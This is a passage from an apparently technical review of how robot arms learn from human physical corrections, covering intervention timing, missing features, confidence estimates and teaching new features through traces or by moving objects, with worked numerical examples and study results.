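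In correction forecasting, a second network takes the last ten seconds of scores from V and predicts how long until the person intervenes. Every trajectory in this test contained a correction, so the network didn't have to predict whether the person would intervene.

| Pairs used to fit V | Goal error, linear V | Goal error, nonlinear V | Forecast error, nonlinear V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected over planned, whole trajectory | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
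| Corrected over planned, by timestep | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady fall, neighbouring steps | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Steady fall, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 1.14 s |
| Peak and drop, neighbouring steps | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.11 s |
| Peak and drop, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 1.20 s |

These figures come from the model-selection stage. The biggest difference is between linear and nonlinear functions. With timestep pairs, the goal error was 1.574 when V was a weighted sum of features and 0.073 when it was a small neural network. These errors correspond to missing the goal by roughly 5 centimetres and 1 centimetre. Most of the methods that update weights from a push assume a weighted sum, which seems to have been too simple here.

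Timestep pairs were best for inferring the goal, and a steady fall was best for forecasting. The forecasts also depended on training on a long enough stretch of motion. When training concentrated on the last second or two before the intervention, the error for the steady fall rose from 0.94 to 1.89 seconds.

Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the two kinds of evidence by fitting one value function to the timestep pairs and another to the steady fall. The combination had the lowest goal error and the second-lowest forecasting error. It wasn't significantly better than the best single model on either test, so its main advantage is performing well on both.

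The pairs from before the intervention worked surprisingly well for goal inference, given that they contain nothing about where the person moved the arm. The robot's motion may have provided some of this information. The researchers had planned some of the robot's failures to end only slightly off target, so in those cases it would have been moving toward the right area no matter when the person stepped in.

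As a control, they shuffled the order of the scores before forecasting, which made the forecasts significantly worse for every model in the final comparison except the one trained on timestep pairs, or five of the six. The order of the scores therefore matters as well as their size, but this doesn't show that the scores follow the person's changing opinion. The features include the distance to the goal, so the scores may also reveal how far through the task the robot is. None of the six models used elapsed time alone, so the comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

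The results also held for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Only two of the models did significantly worse on new people, each on one of the two tests. But all the participants were pursuing the same goal and expected a bonus for successful placements, so the result suggests that people react in similar ways to a robot that is failing at a shared task. It does not show whether the method could learn that one person minds coffee near a laptop and another doesn't.

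Wang and Fitzgerald did not use V to control a robot, so nobody yet knows whether it would reduce the need for corrections. Controlling a robot with V would be a harder test, because a robot searching for the motion with the highest score might choose one very different from any the participants had judged.

### Modelling the decision to intervene

The comparisons above treat the moment of intervention as a marker that divides the robot's motion into before and after. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model the decision itself. They assume that the person intervenes when their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

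P(intervene) = Φ(Q(own action) − expected Q(robot's action) − c)

Q is the long-run value of an action, and c is the effort of intervening. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the middle term depends on their mental model of the robot.

Suppose moving the cup aside is worth 3 to the person, letting it continue toward the laptop is worth 1, and c is 1. If they expect the arm to continue, the probability that they intervene is 84%. If they think there is an even chance that the arm will turn away by itself, which would also be worth 3, the probability drops to 50%. If they expect the arm to continue but are sitting across the room, so that c is 3, the probability is 16%. They care equally about the laptop in all three cases.

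If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so the method doesn't require Q. It can instead train one network to represent how the person would act and another to represent what they expect from the robot. Moments without an intervention help train both networks.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested this on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while competing imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained directly on earlier ones. The method also did well in simulation, but the simulated supervisors followed the same model of intervention that the method assumes.

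Wang and Fitzgerald adapted MILE to learn value functions and found that it did significantly worse than their combined model at inferring goals and forecasting. But MILE is designed to improve a robot's policy, and they didn't test how well it does that.

MILE is limited because it considers only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people also take time into account, for example by waiting to see whether a failure is recoverable. *Q-OIL* provides evidence that this matters. A lack of recent progress distinguished the moments when its eight participants intervened. The expected chance of success had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps, but the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best available one, as at other times.

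The researchers turned this into a simple rule that predicts an intervention when progress over a recent window falls below a threshold. On data held back from fitting, the rule identified 61% of the interventions, and 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action identified 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Lack of progress is the better clue, but most of the time when the rule predicts an intervention, the person leaves the robot alone.

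These findings also complicate the assumption of a steady fall. If an arm hovers in one place without making progress, its value may be flat, yet the pairs would still rank each moment below the one before. The model may forecast well because it captures the general trend, even if many of its individual comparisons are wrong.

### Learning before the push is finished

An earlier study from the same group as Wang and Fitzgerald, published in February 2026, examined when timing is useful. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* draws on the full dataset of 120 people, with 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections. The researchers first trained a network to predict, from seven features of the robot's motion, the probability that a person would have intervened by each time step. They then applied Bayes' rule:

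P(goal | time of intervention, trajectory) ∝ P(time of intervention | goal, trajectory)

A goal becomes more likely if it would have given the person a reason to intervene when they did. For example, if the person grabs the arm just after it begins to move away from the blue hole, the blue hole becomes a more likely goal.

The researchers compared this estimate with one based on where the person grasped the arm and how they first moved it. They also combined the two, with weights of 0.8 for timing and 0.2 for position. For corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned trajectory, the combination was significantly more accurate than either estimate alone. When they included corrections from the final tenth, the combination was worse than position alone. By then the arm was often so close to the goal that its position was enough to identify the goal.

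Timing also added nothing once the researchers knew where the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. So timing is most useful when the robot has to guess the person's intention before it can see the whole correction. It may remain useful for longer in tasks where the end point reveals less. For instance, where someone sets down a cup doesn't show why they kept it away from the laptop on the way.

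The study also offers some evidence about what people respond to. A network using all seven features predicted interventions better than one given only a measure of the trajectory's efficiency. Removing the distance to the goal from the features improved some predictions, and the researchers suggest that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it has left to go.

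*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts where the robot would have gone if the person had not intervened, and assumes that the person's corrective action would also have been better than the robot's action in the next few predicted states. If someone pushes the arm left when it is 20 centimetres from the laptop, the robot also learns to prefer moving left at 15 and 10. The robot can therefore learn about dangerous states it never reached. The method trains the policy directly, without estimating a reward. But looking too far ahead causes errors, because a push that makes sense before the arm reaches the laptop may be wrong once the arm has passed it.

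### When the timing is misleading

Even attentive people are inconsistent about when they intervene. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marked times for the same video differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A robot should therefore treat the moment of intervention as a rough indication of when things went wrong. This matters for methods such as *RLIF* (2023), which derives its reward signal from the decision to intervene.

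A distracted supervisor is a more serious problem. In the example at the start of this section, the person did nothing at 40 centimetres, which reduced the probability that they were strict from 61% to 40%. If there was an even chance that they were looking at their phone, the probability falls only to 53%, so their waiting provides much less evidence. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with less spare mental capacity took longer to take back control when the car asked them to. A busy person might take even longer without such a request.

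Distraction can also put the comparisons in the wrong order. Suppose the arm swings over the laptop while the person is reading a message, then moves clear and heads for the edge of the table, where the person stops it. The steady-fall assumption implies that hovering over the laptop was better than moving clear of it. The peak-and-drop version can lead to the same mistake if it places the peak too early.

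A supervisor's caution distorts these comparisons less. Someone who stops the cup at 40 centimetres supplies the pair V(50) > V(40), while someone who waits until 20 adds V(40) > V(30) and V(30) > V(20). Both sets of pairs imply that closer is worse, so the ranking doesn't depend on how early the supervisor acts. But the pairs don't show how close is too close. A method that treats waiting as approval can estimate this limit, at the risk of mistaking general nervousness about robots for concern about the laptop.

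How cautious people are also depends on the robot's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot that was on course to succeed in either 75% or 25% of its attempts. People corrected the more competent robot earlier, as long as its motion wasn't deliberately misleading, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and correct it later.

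| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of would-be successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of would-be failures that people let pass | 2.8% | 11.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They advise giving less weight to what an incompetent robot did before a correction, since people may have put up with behaviour they didn't like. The value functions of Wang and Fitzgerald score only the robot's motion, not its past performance, so they can't be used to tell whether people approved of the behaviour or had lowered their standards.

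A different difficulty arises when people correct a robot that would have succeeded anyway. Recording the correction as a pair that favours the corrected path over the planned one assumes that the person compared the two, but they never saw the rest of the plan. If the arm was about to turn away from the laptop on its own, the person was rejecting the path they feared, and the robot would wrongly learn that its actual plan was worse. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by displaying the robot's predicted path, so the person can judge it before deciding whether to step in.

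But an intervention isn't necessarily a mistake just because the robot would have succeeded without it. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a study of everyday driving in which most of the takeovers drivers initiated weren't required. The drivers were adjusting the car's behaviour to suit their wishes, and those who did so more often were less satisfied with the system. In the shape-placing task, success meant getting the shape into the right hole, so the researchers could call a correction unnecessary if the robot would have done that anyway. A coffee robot that delivers every cup without a spill may still pass closer to the laptop than its owner likes, and the owner's interventions would be the main evidence of that.

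## When the robot lacks the feature the person cares about

The update rule can only change the weights of features the robot already has. If it has no feature for the laptop, a push away from the laptop wrongly changes the weights of other features.

Suppose the robot evaluates paths by the cup's height above the table and the path's length, with cost weights of 0.2 and 1.0. Its planned path crosses the laptop and has feature totals of (6, 10). The person pushes the arm sideways, but the cup also drops a little because it is hard to push an arm exactly sideways. The corrected path has totals of (4, 11). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.9.

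The robot has now learned to carry the cup lower and to put less weight on distance. Neither feature distinguishes a path over the laptop from a path beside it, so the next path may well cross the laptop again, closer to the keyboard. If the person repeats the push, the weight on height goes up again. Updating only one feature per push doesn't help, because the robot would choose to update height.

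*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. A person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also moves the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay low. The robot's model is misspecified, meaning that no reward it can represent matches what the person wants.

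### Why uncertainty about the weights is not enough

A robot can still make this mistake if it keeps a probability for every possible set of weights instead of a single best estimate. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so the probabilities don't show when every candidate is wrong.

Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the person cares mainly about height or mainly about path length. A sideways push is improbable either way, with a probability of 0.002 if the person cares about height and 0.0002 if they care about length. Bayes' rule then gives height a probability of 91%. The result would be the same if the two figures were 0.2 and 0.02, because dividing by their total discards how poorly both explanations predict the push. A second push like the first raises the probability of height to 99%, so more corrections make the robot more certain of something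 false.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that has the same problem. The method tracks the feature weights with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty together, and plans around the features whose weights are least uncertain. But in a standard Kalman filter, each observation reduces the uncertainty by an amount that doesn't depend on how well the observation fits the current estimate.

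A longer list of features would make gaps rarer, but no list is sure to cover everything a person might want. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a robot that keeps rebuilding its list to fit new data may overfit to the latest corrections. They propose that the robot estimate how well any of its candidate objectives can explain what the person did.

### Finding the smallest push

Someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed it down. If they pushed it mostly sideways and it happened to drop, they probably weren't trying to lower it. The detection method measures how well the push fits the goal of lowering the cup.

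The robot first works out how much the push changed the features it knows about. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same change. If the actual push was about that small, the known features explain it well. If a much smaller push would have been enough, the person was probably trying to change something else as well.

Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest one. The model assumes that the person first decides what feature values they want and then tries to reach them with little effort. Using Laplace's method again, the probability of the push is proportional to

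β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of action dimensions and λ sets how much effort counts. As before, β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward, but the robot now estimates it from each push instead of fixing it in advance. A larger β raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the value that makes the push most probable:

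β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

For example, suppose the person can push in two directions, down and sideways, so k = 2, and let λ = 1. The robot's model has only one feature, height, which depends only on the downward part of the push.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly downward | 4 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Mostly sideways | 4 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Mostly downward, twice as hard | 16 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
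| Mostly sideways, twice as hard | 16 | 2 | 0.07 |

β depends strongly on the direction of the push, as it should. Less desirably, pushing twice as hard in the same direction cuts β to a quarter (last two rows), so a more forceful correction counts as less intelligible.

A value of β means little by itself because changing λ rescales every β. Bobu and colleagues therefore calibrate the estimate with pushes whose purpose they know. They record how β is distributed when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't, then use the two distributions to convert a new β into a probability that the known features explain the push. They do this separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident.

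### Learning less from unexplained pushes

The robot can now adjust the size of the update:

θ ← θ − αw(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

The factor w is the probability that the known features explain the push, given β and the change in the features. To calculate it, the robot compares two explanations of the corrected path. In one, the person chose the path because its features have a low cost. In the other, the features are unrelated to the person's aims and vary at random around those of the planned path. The calculation uses the new weights, which also depend on w, so the robot has to solve for both numerically.

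When w = 1, this is the ordinary update rule. In the example at the start of this section, w = 0.9 would raise the weight on height from 0.2 to 0.38, and w = 0.1 would raise it only to 0.22. With w = 0.1, the robot still has no feature for the laptop, but the correction distorts its weight on height much less.

To check whether β distinguishes the two kinds of push, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Each person corrected the cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body, and the robot did no learning. When the researchers analysed the recordings, they varied which features the robot had, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, probably because some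 people pushed more cleanly than others. The unexplained pushes also changed the known features considerably, and the ordinary update rule would have treated those changes as intentional.

Another 12 people then corrected the arm as it learned. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the feature that participants had to correct. Each person tried both the ordinary update rule and the one that estimates β.

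When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured as the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the actual one. The weights also changed less. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference in regret (p = 0.9991), so estimating β didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary learning. Participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't help it learn what the person wants.

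### When the wrong feature fits

Sometimes a feature the robot already has explains the person's behaviour very well even though the person cares about something else. If a vase stands beside the laptop, a push away from the laptop may also be an efficient way to move the cup away from the vase. A robot that has a feature only for the vase will then wrongly infer, with high confidence, that the person wants the cup kept away from the vase.

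Bobu and colleagues found this problem in 2020 when they extended the method to demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories. Doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

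When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, so when people tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it spread its probability over all the weights and put most of it on the lowest values of β. The method worked as intended in both cases.

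The researchers then repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that these demonstrations were about the laptop. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in its interpretation of their demonstrations. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, but the laptop remained the favoured explanation.

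More data helps only if it separates the two features. If the laptop and vase stay side by side, the robot may not be able to tell which one the person cares about, even after a hundred pushes. One push after someone has moved the vase might be enough.

### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot detects that its features are inadequate, it can ignore the correction, stop, or ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to ask. If β, the robot's confidence that its features explain the correction, falls below a threshold, the robot requests a few feature traces, which are movements from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak.

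To teach the robot closeness to the laptop, the person places its hand directly above the laptop and moves the hand outward until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights. Unlike a demonstration of the task, each of these traces starts exactly where the cup should never be, so it covers bad states that good demonstrations avoid.

The robot represents the new feature as a neural network that takes the positions of its joints and of nearby objects. Each earlier state on a trace should have a higher feature value than each later one, with some allowance for human error. The network learns from these pairs of states much as Mehta and Losey's network learns from pairs of trajectories, with feature values in place of rewards. A trace with 31 states provides 465 ordered pairs, so even a few traces contain a lot of information. The orderings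 don't show how one trace compares with another, so the method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. If they don't, the person can give the start and end values as percentages.

The new feature begins with a weight of zero. The robot then applies the update rule to the push it couldn't explain. In the coffee example, if the push reduced closeness to the laptop from 5 to 2, the new feature's weight rises to 0.3. The method updates only the feature that changed most, here the new one, so the weight on height stays at 0.2.

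The researchers first taught six features themselves, using a real seven-jointed arm. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 states that the arm could reach, many of them far from the traces. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) report in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended account of the work, that four traces were enough for the network to learn closeness to the laptop and height above the table well. Harder features needed more traces. The network learned only the general shape of one of these, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them.

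The network was hard to train on positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations. The researchers therefore gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others, so a designer still had to decide what kind of information the missing feature might depend on.

They then compared the method with deep IRL, which uses a neural network to learn a reward from complete demonstrations. Each of the three tasks left out one feature (laptop, table or distance from the person), and both methods could use the other features. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones on all three tasks (p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more states. Trajectories planned with those rewards were also better (p = 0.0001). The comparison favours traces in one respect, because the teacher knew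 exactly which feature was missing and gave data about that feature alone, though a person who has just pushed the arm away from their laptop probably also knows which feature the robot is missing.

### Can ordinary users teach features?

Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator, where 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds, dragged a robot arm with a cursor. After practising on one feature, each participant gave ten traces for each of three other features.

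The features participants taught had much smaller errors than randomly initialised ones (p < 0.0001). They didn't differ significantly from features taught by experts (p = 0.0964), though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Several people said they knew what they wanted to show but found the interface frustrating.

The researchers next used these features to learn rewards, using experts' corrections to set the weights. When only one feature was missing, the rewards were more accurate than those from deep IRL (p < 0.0001), even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm. But when the robot started with no features and had to learn every one from novices, Bobu and colleagues found no significant advantage. Errors in several features may add up, so the method looks more useful for adding a missing feature to a good set than for learning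 the whole set.

The study also told participants which feature to teach and showed them what it looked like, so it didn't test whether people can identify the feature behind their own correction. Someone protecting a laptop probably can, but someone who finds the arm's motion unpleasant may not know whether the cause is its speed, closeness or sudden turns. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that people might not know how to teach. They also expect traces to be awkward for strict limits, where the feature changes suddenly instead of fading with distance.

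### Missing features and features that fail to move

A robot may learn a laptop feature that works in one room but fails in another. Suppose the laptop was always on the left side of the table during training. If the network learned to avoid that part of the table, the robot won't avoid carrying coffee over the laptop after someone moves the laptop to the right.

The person will push the arm away, and β will be low, as it would be if the robot lacked the feature. If the robot asks for a new feature each time, it will end up with one for every place the laptop has been. Lourenço and colleagues point out that these added features can create more accidental correlations. They propose checking whether an existing feature would explain the push if that feature moved with the object.

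In their setup, each feature depends on the positions of the robot and all the objects, but the robot doesn't know which feature belongs to which object. If a vase stood on top of the laptop during training, for example, the robot can't tell which of them it learned to avoid. When someone moves the laptop and then corrects the arm near its new location, the robot follows these steps:

1. It measures how far the laptop has moved.
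2. It shifts the planned and corrected trajectories back by that distance, as if the laptop were still in its old position.
3. For each feature, it finds the smallest push that would have produced the same change there, and calculates a new confidence from the formula for β.
4. If the confidence is high for some feature, that feature probably belongs to the laptop, and the robot moves it to the new location.
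5. If the confidence is low for every feature, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

To move the feature, the robot gives each state near the new location the value that the corresponding state had near the old one. Lourenço and colleagues call this data augmentation because it extends the feature's training to new positions without asking the person for more examples. The robot must also work out suitable joint angles, since its base stays in place while its hand moves. It then uses the same push to update the weights.

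The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm, with a black rectangle for the laptop and a white cube for the vase. They moved the laptop and used a cursor to push the arm away from it. With the laptop in its new location, both features totaled zero before and after the push, so neither could explain it. When the robot shifted the trajectories back to the old location, the laptop feature's total fell from 20.13 on the planned path to 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature's total stayed at zero.

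A change of zero requires no push, so confidence in the vase feature was low. For the laptop feature, the smallest push equaled the actual one, so confidence was high (strictly, β is infinite, because the formula divides by zero). The robot correctly moved the laptop feature to the new location.

This shows that the calculation can work, but it is a very easy case. The vase was far from all four trajectories, so there was no competing explanation. Lourenço and colleagues don't report how often the method picks the wrong feature, or how it compares with learning a new feature each time. The method also assumes that each push corrects only one feature and that the moved objects are known, though they suggest that the robot could try several possibilities if they aren't. Someone has to tune the threshold between high and low confidence in advance. If nobody corrects the arm, the robot treats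 the move as unimportant, which is risky when the person may not have been watching.

The method can't repair a feature that was learned incorrectly from too little data. It also doesn't address features that the robot has but that people barely show in their demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies that problem.

### Moving objects and using words

Sometimes no movement of the robot can show which object a feature belongs to. Ngui and colleagues simulated a laptop with a cup beside it, where the person wanted the arm to avoid only the laptop. When they made traces by moving the robot, every model they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, one of their models, which used each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand, learned approximately the right feature. The method from *Feature Expansive Reward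 Learning* still couldn't connect the feature to the laptop.

The researchers also tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the robot was carrying an open cup. The earlier method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its inputs contained no information about lids, so more traces wouldn't have helped. Two of the new models had almost no error for closed cups, where the laptop doesn't matter, so they may be better at learning this kind of distinction. But the researchers had to label which cups were open, and they made all the traces themselves, so it's not yet known whether other people would find this kind of teaching natural.

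A person can also say what is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that gives a spoken or written correction to a language model, which edits the robot's list of features. In response to "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The system uses words only to decide which features matter, and learns their weights from demonstrations.

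The three kinds of edit are useful because a feature list can be wrong in different ways. The researchers compared their system with one that can only add features, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In simple navigation tasks, the add-only system scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one.

Words are much less ambiguous than a push, but the language model still relies on assumptions about what people usually want. Most people who protect a laptop would probably protect a phone too, but someone who doesn't mind coffee near an old calculator would have to correct the robot again.

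### Should a robot discount what it does not understand?

Learning less from corrections that the robot can't explain is risky. The correction its model explains least well may be the most important one, because nobody anticipated it. The robot could wrongly attribute the correction to human error when its own model is missing a feature.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some assistive settings a robot may be right to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. In the coffee example, the arm would yield while the person was pushing and then swing back over the laptop. The person would probably push harder the next time, which would lower β further.

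Low confidence is a reason not to change the weights, but the robot can still follow the corrected path for the rest of the run. The cup then avoids the laptop, and the robot doesn't draw a false conclusion about height. For collaborative tasks, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification when no set of weights explains the person's behaviour.

A robot should need stronger evidence to learn from a correction than to obey it, because learning from a mistaken correction can do more lasting harm. If someone bumps the arm by accident and the robot follows the new path, the result is usually one odd delivery, but if it also learns from the bump, it may behave worse on every later delivery. The robot still needs to check for immediate dangers, since a bump could send the cup toward the edge of the table. But it shouldn't return to its old path just because it doesn't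 know why the person pushed it.

If the robot obeys a correction without learning from it, the person has to make the same correction on every run until the robot acquires the missing feature. This is safer than learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't save the person much work. Detecting that a feature is missing is therefore most useful when the robot then asks a question or requests traces.

### Human error or a gap in the model?

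Before asking the person to teach it a new feature, the robot should check whether it needs one. A low β can also mean that the person pushed clumsily, which happens often enough to matter. In *Q-OIL*, people's actions were further from the best available action when they took over from a robot than when they gave demonstrations.

The model of human behaviour can also be wrong. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the height at every point along the path, so the path that scored best went straight down and then along the table. After a single demonstration, the robot's estimate of what the person wanted was often uncertain, even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer.

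Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model of human choice. Lourenço and colleagues leave the same problem for future work. The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. If the person just finds it hard to push the arm straight, teaching the robot a new feature won't help, and the robot may learn a feature that represents nothing the person cares about.

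Repeated corrections can help distinguish a missing feature from random slips, because slips should vary in direction while a missing feature should produce a pattern. If every push near the laptop has an unexplained sideways part that points away from it, clumsiness is an unlikely explanation. A single value of β doesn't capture this pattern because it depends on the size of the unexplained part, not its direction, so equally strong pushes to the left and right can give the same value.

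A pattern in the corrections isn't conclusive either. Someone who always stands on the same side of the table may pull the arm toward themselves every time because pulling is easier than pushing. The robot could mistake this habit for a preference about where the cup should go. Corrections from a different position would help distinguish the habit from a preference, as would asking the person.

More flexible models make gaps rarer but harder to detect. A robot with only two features will quickly receive a push that neither can explain. A neural network working from raw positions can find some reward that fits almost any single push, so it will rarely have low confidence, even when that reward isn't what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a model would need many varied corrections to show that no single reward could explain them all.

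## Feature-missing and feature-inducing setups

No published study of corrections appears to use the names "feature-missing setup" and "feature-inducing setup", so neither has a settled definition. In the closest experiment, Ngui and colleagues compare two ways of teaching a robot a feature it lacks. The person either moves the robot's arm without changing the scene, or moves the objects around the robot while it repeats the same motion.

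### What each kind of correction changes

In both cases, the coffee robot starts with no feature for the laptop. The person can teach it one by drawing the robot's hand away from the laptop, using the feature traces that Bobu and colleagues introduced. Alternatively, the person can watch the arm carry the cup over the laptop and slide the laptop aside until the motion looks acceptable. Ngui and colleagues have built an extended reality system that records both kinds of trace with a virtual robot, so people can teach the feature without holding real coffee over a real laptop.

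Suppose the robot's hand is directly over the laptop, a vase stands 25 centimetres to the right, and the edge of the table is 60 centimetres to the left. The person can either move the hand 30 centimetres to the left or slide the laptop the same distance.

| Distance in centimetres | At the start | After moving the hand | After moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand to laptop | 0 | 30 | 30 |
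| Hand to vase | 25 | 55 | 25 |
| Hand to table edge | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Laptop to vase | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| Laptop to table edge | 60 | 60 | 30 |

Both corrections, moving the hand and sliding the laptop, leave the same distance between the two. But moving the hand also takes it away from the vase and toward the edge of the table, and the person could have wanted either of those changes. Sliding the laptop rules out both explanations because the hand stays where it was.

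Ngui and colleagues conclude that only the moved object can explain the edit. This is right about the robot's motion, but the edit doesn't show why the person moved the object, or which of its relations to other things mattered. As the last two rows show, sliding the laptop also takes it away from the vase and toward the edge. The person may have been worried about water from the vase, or may have wanted the laptop within reach.

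Once the robot has a feature for the laptop, an edit can change the weight on that feature without changing the weight on path length. In the earlier worked example, a push raised the weight on closeness to the laptop from 0.2 to 0.5, but also wrongly lowered the weight on path length from 1.0 to 0.9. If the person had reduced closeness by the same amount by sliding the laptop, the update rule would still have raised the closeness weight to 0.5, but it would have left the path length weight at 1.0 because the path would have been the same length.

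For the same reason, the edit doesn't show how long a detour the person would accept. Someone in a hurry might move the laptop so that the arm can keep going straight. A push is more informative here, since it shows the person was willing to accept a longer path.

Some preferences are about two objects, neither of which the robot is holding. If the person doesn't want a full cup standing next to the laptop, moving an empty robot arm won't show it, because the distance between the cup and the laptop stays the same. To show it, the person has to move the cup or the laptop.

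### From an edit to a likelihood

Ngui and colleagues' method learns from edits much as the earlier method learns from feature traces. As the person slides the laptop out from under the hand, each earlier scene should have more of the unwanted feature than each later one. The likelihood has the same form as Mehta and Losey's formula for comparing trajectories, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with feature values in place of rewards:

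P(earlier state has more of the feature) = exp(φ(earlier)) / [exp(φ(earlier)) + exp(φ(later))]

Here φ is the value, between 0 and 1, that the network gives to a state. The method also keeps the assumption that all traces share a starting value and a final value. For edits, this means every trace should begin with an equally bad scene and end with an equally good one.

An edit can show which of two objects matters when a movement of the arm can't. Suppose the robot is choosing between two possible features, closeness to the laptop and closeness to the vase, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one that matters. If the person moves the hand away from both objects, and both features fall from 1 to 0, the ordering has a probability of 73% under either explanation, so the robot learns nothing about which object matters. If the person slides the laptop away instead, the laptop feature falls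 from 1 to 0 and the vase feature doesn't change. The ordering still has a probability of 73% under the first explanation but only 50% under the second, so the probability that the laptop matters rises to 59%. After five independent edits of this kind, it would be 87%.

The method trains one network on many pairs and doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it makes the same comparison. It assumes that the person chose between the scene before the change and the scene after it. It doesn't account for why they moved the laptop instead of moving the vase or leaving everything alone.

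Those other options could affect the inference. Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a choice from everything the person could have done. Suppose the person can slide the laptop, slide the vase or do nothing, and that moving the object they care about is worth 1 and the other two options are worth 0. A Boltzmann-rational person (with β = 1) who cares about the laptop slides it 58% of the time, while one who cares about the vase slides the laptop 21% of the time. Seeing the person slide the laptop once would then raise the probability that they care about it to 73%, compared with 59% under the simpler model.

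This extra confidence depends on the person having been free to move the vase. If the vase is too heavy to lift, the only options are to slide the laptop or do nothing, and the probability goes back to 59%. The robot therefore needs to know which objects a person can easily move before it can draw conclusions from the ones they left alone. The pairwise model avoids this problem by ignoring the untouched objects, but it learns more slowly.

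A person who corrects the robot's path chooses among different arm movements through one scene, while a person who edits the scene chooses among different scenes around one movement. Editing the scene makes it easier to see what changed, but it leads to different errors when the robot is wrong about which options the person had. The robot may misjudge how hard it was for the person to push its arm further, whereas with an edit it may overlook a cable that kept a laptop from moving further.

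### How the network ties a feature to an object

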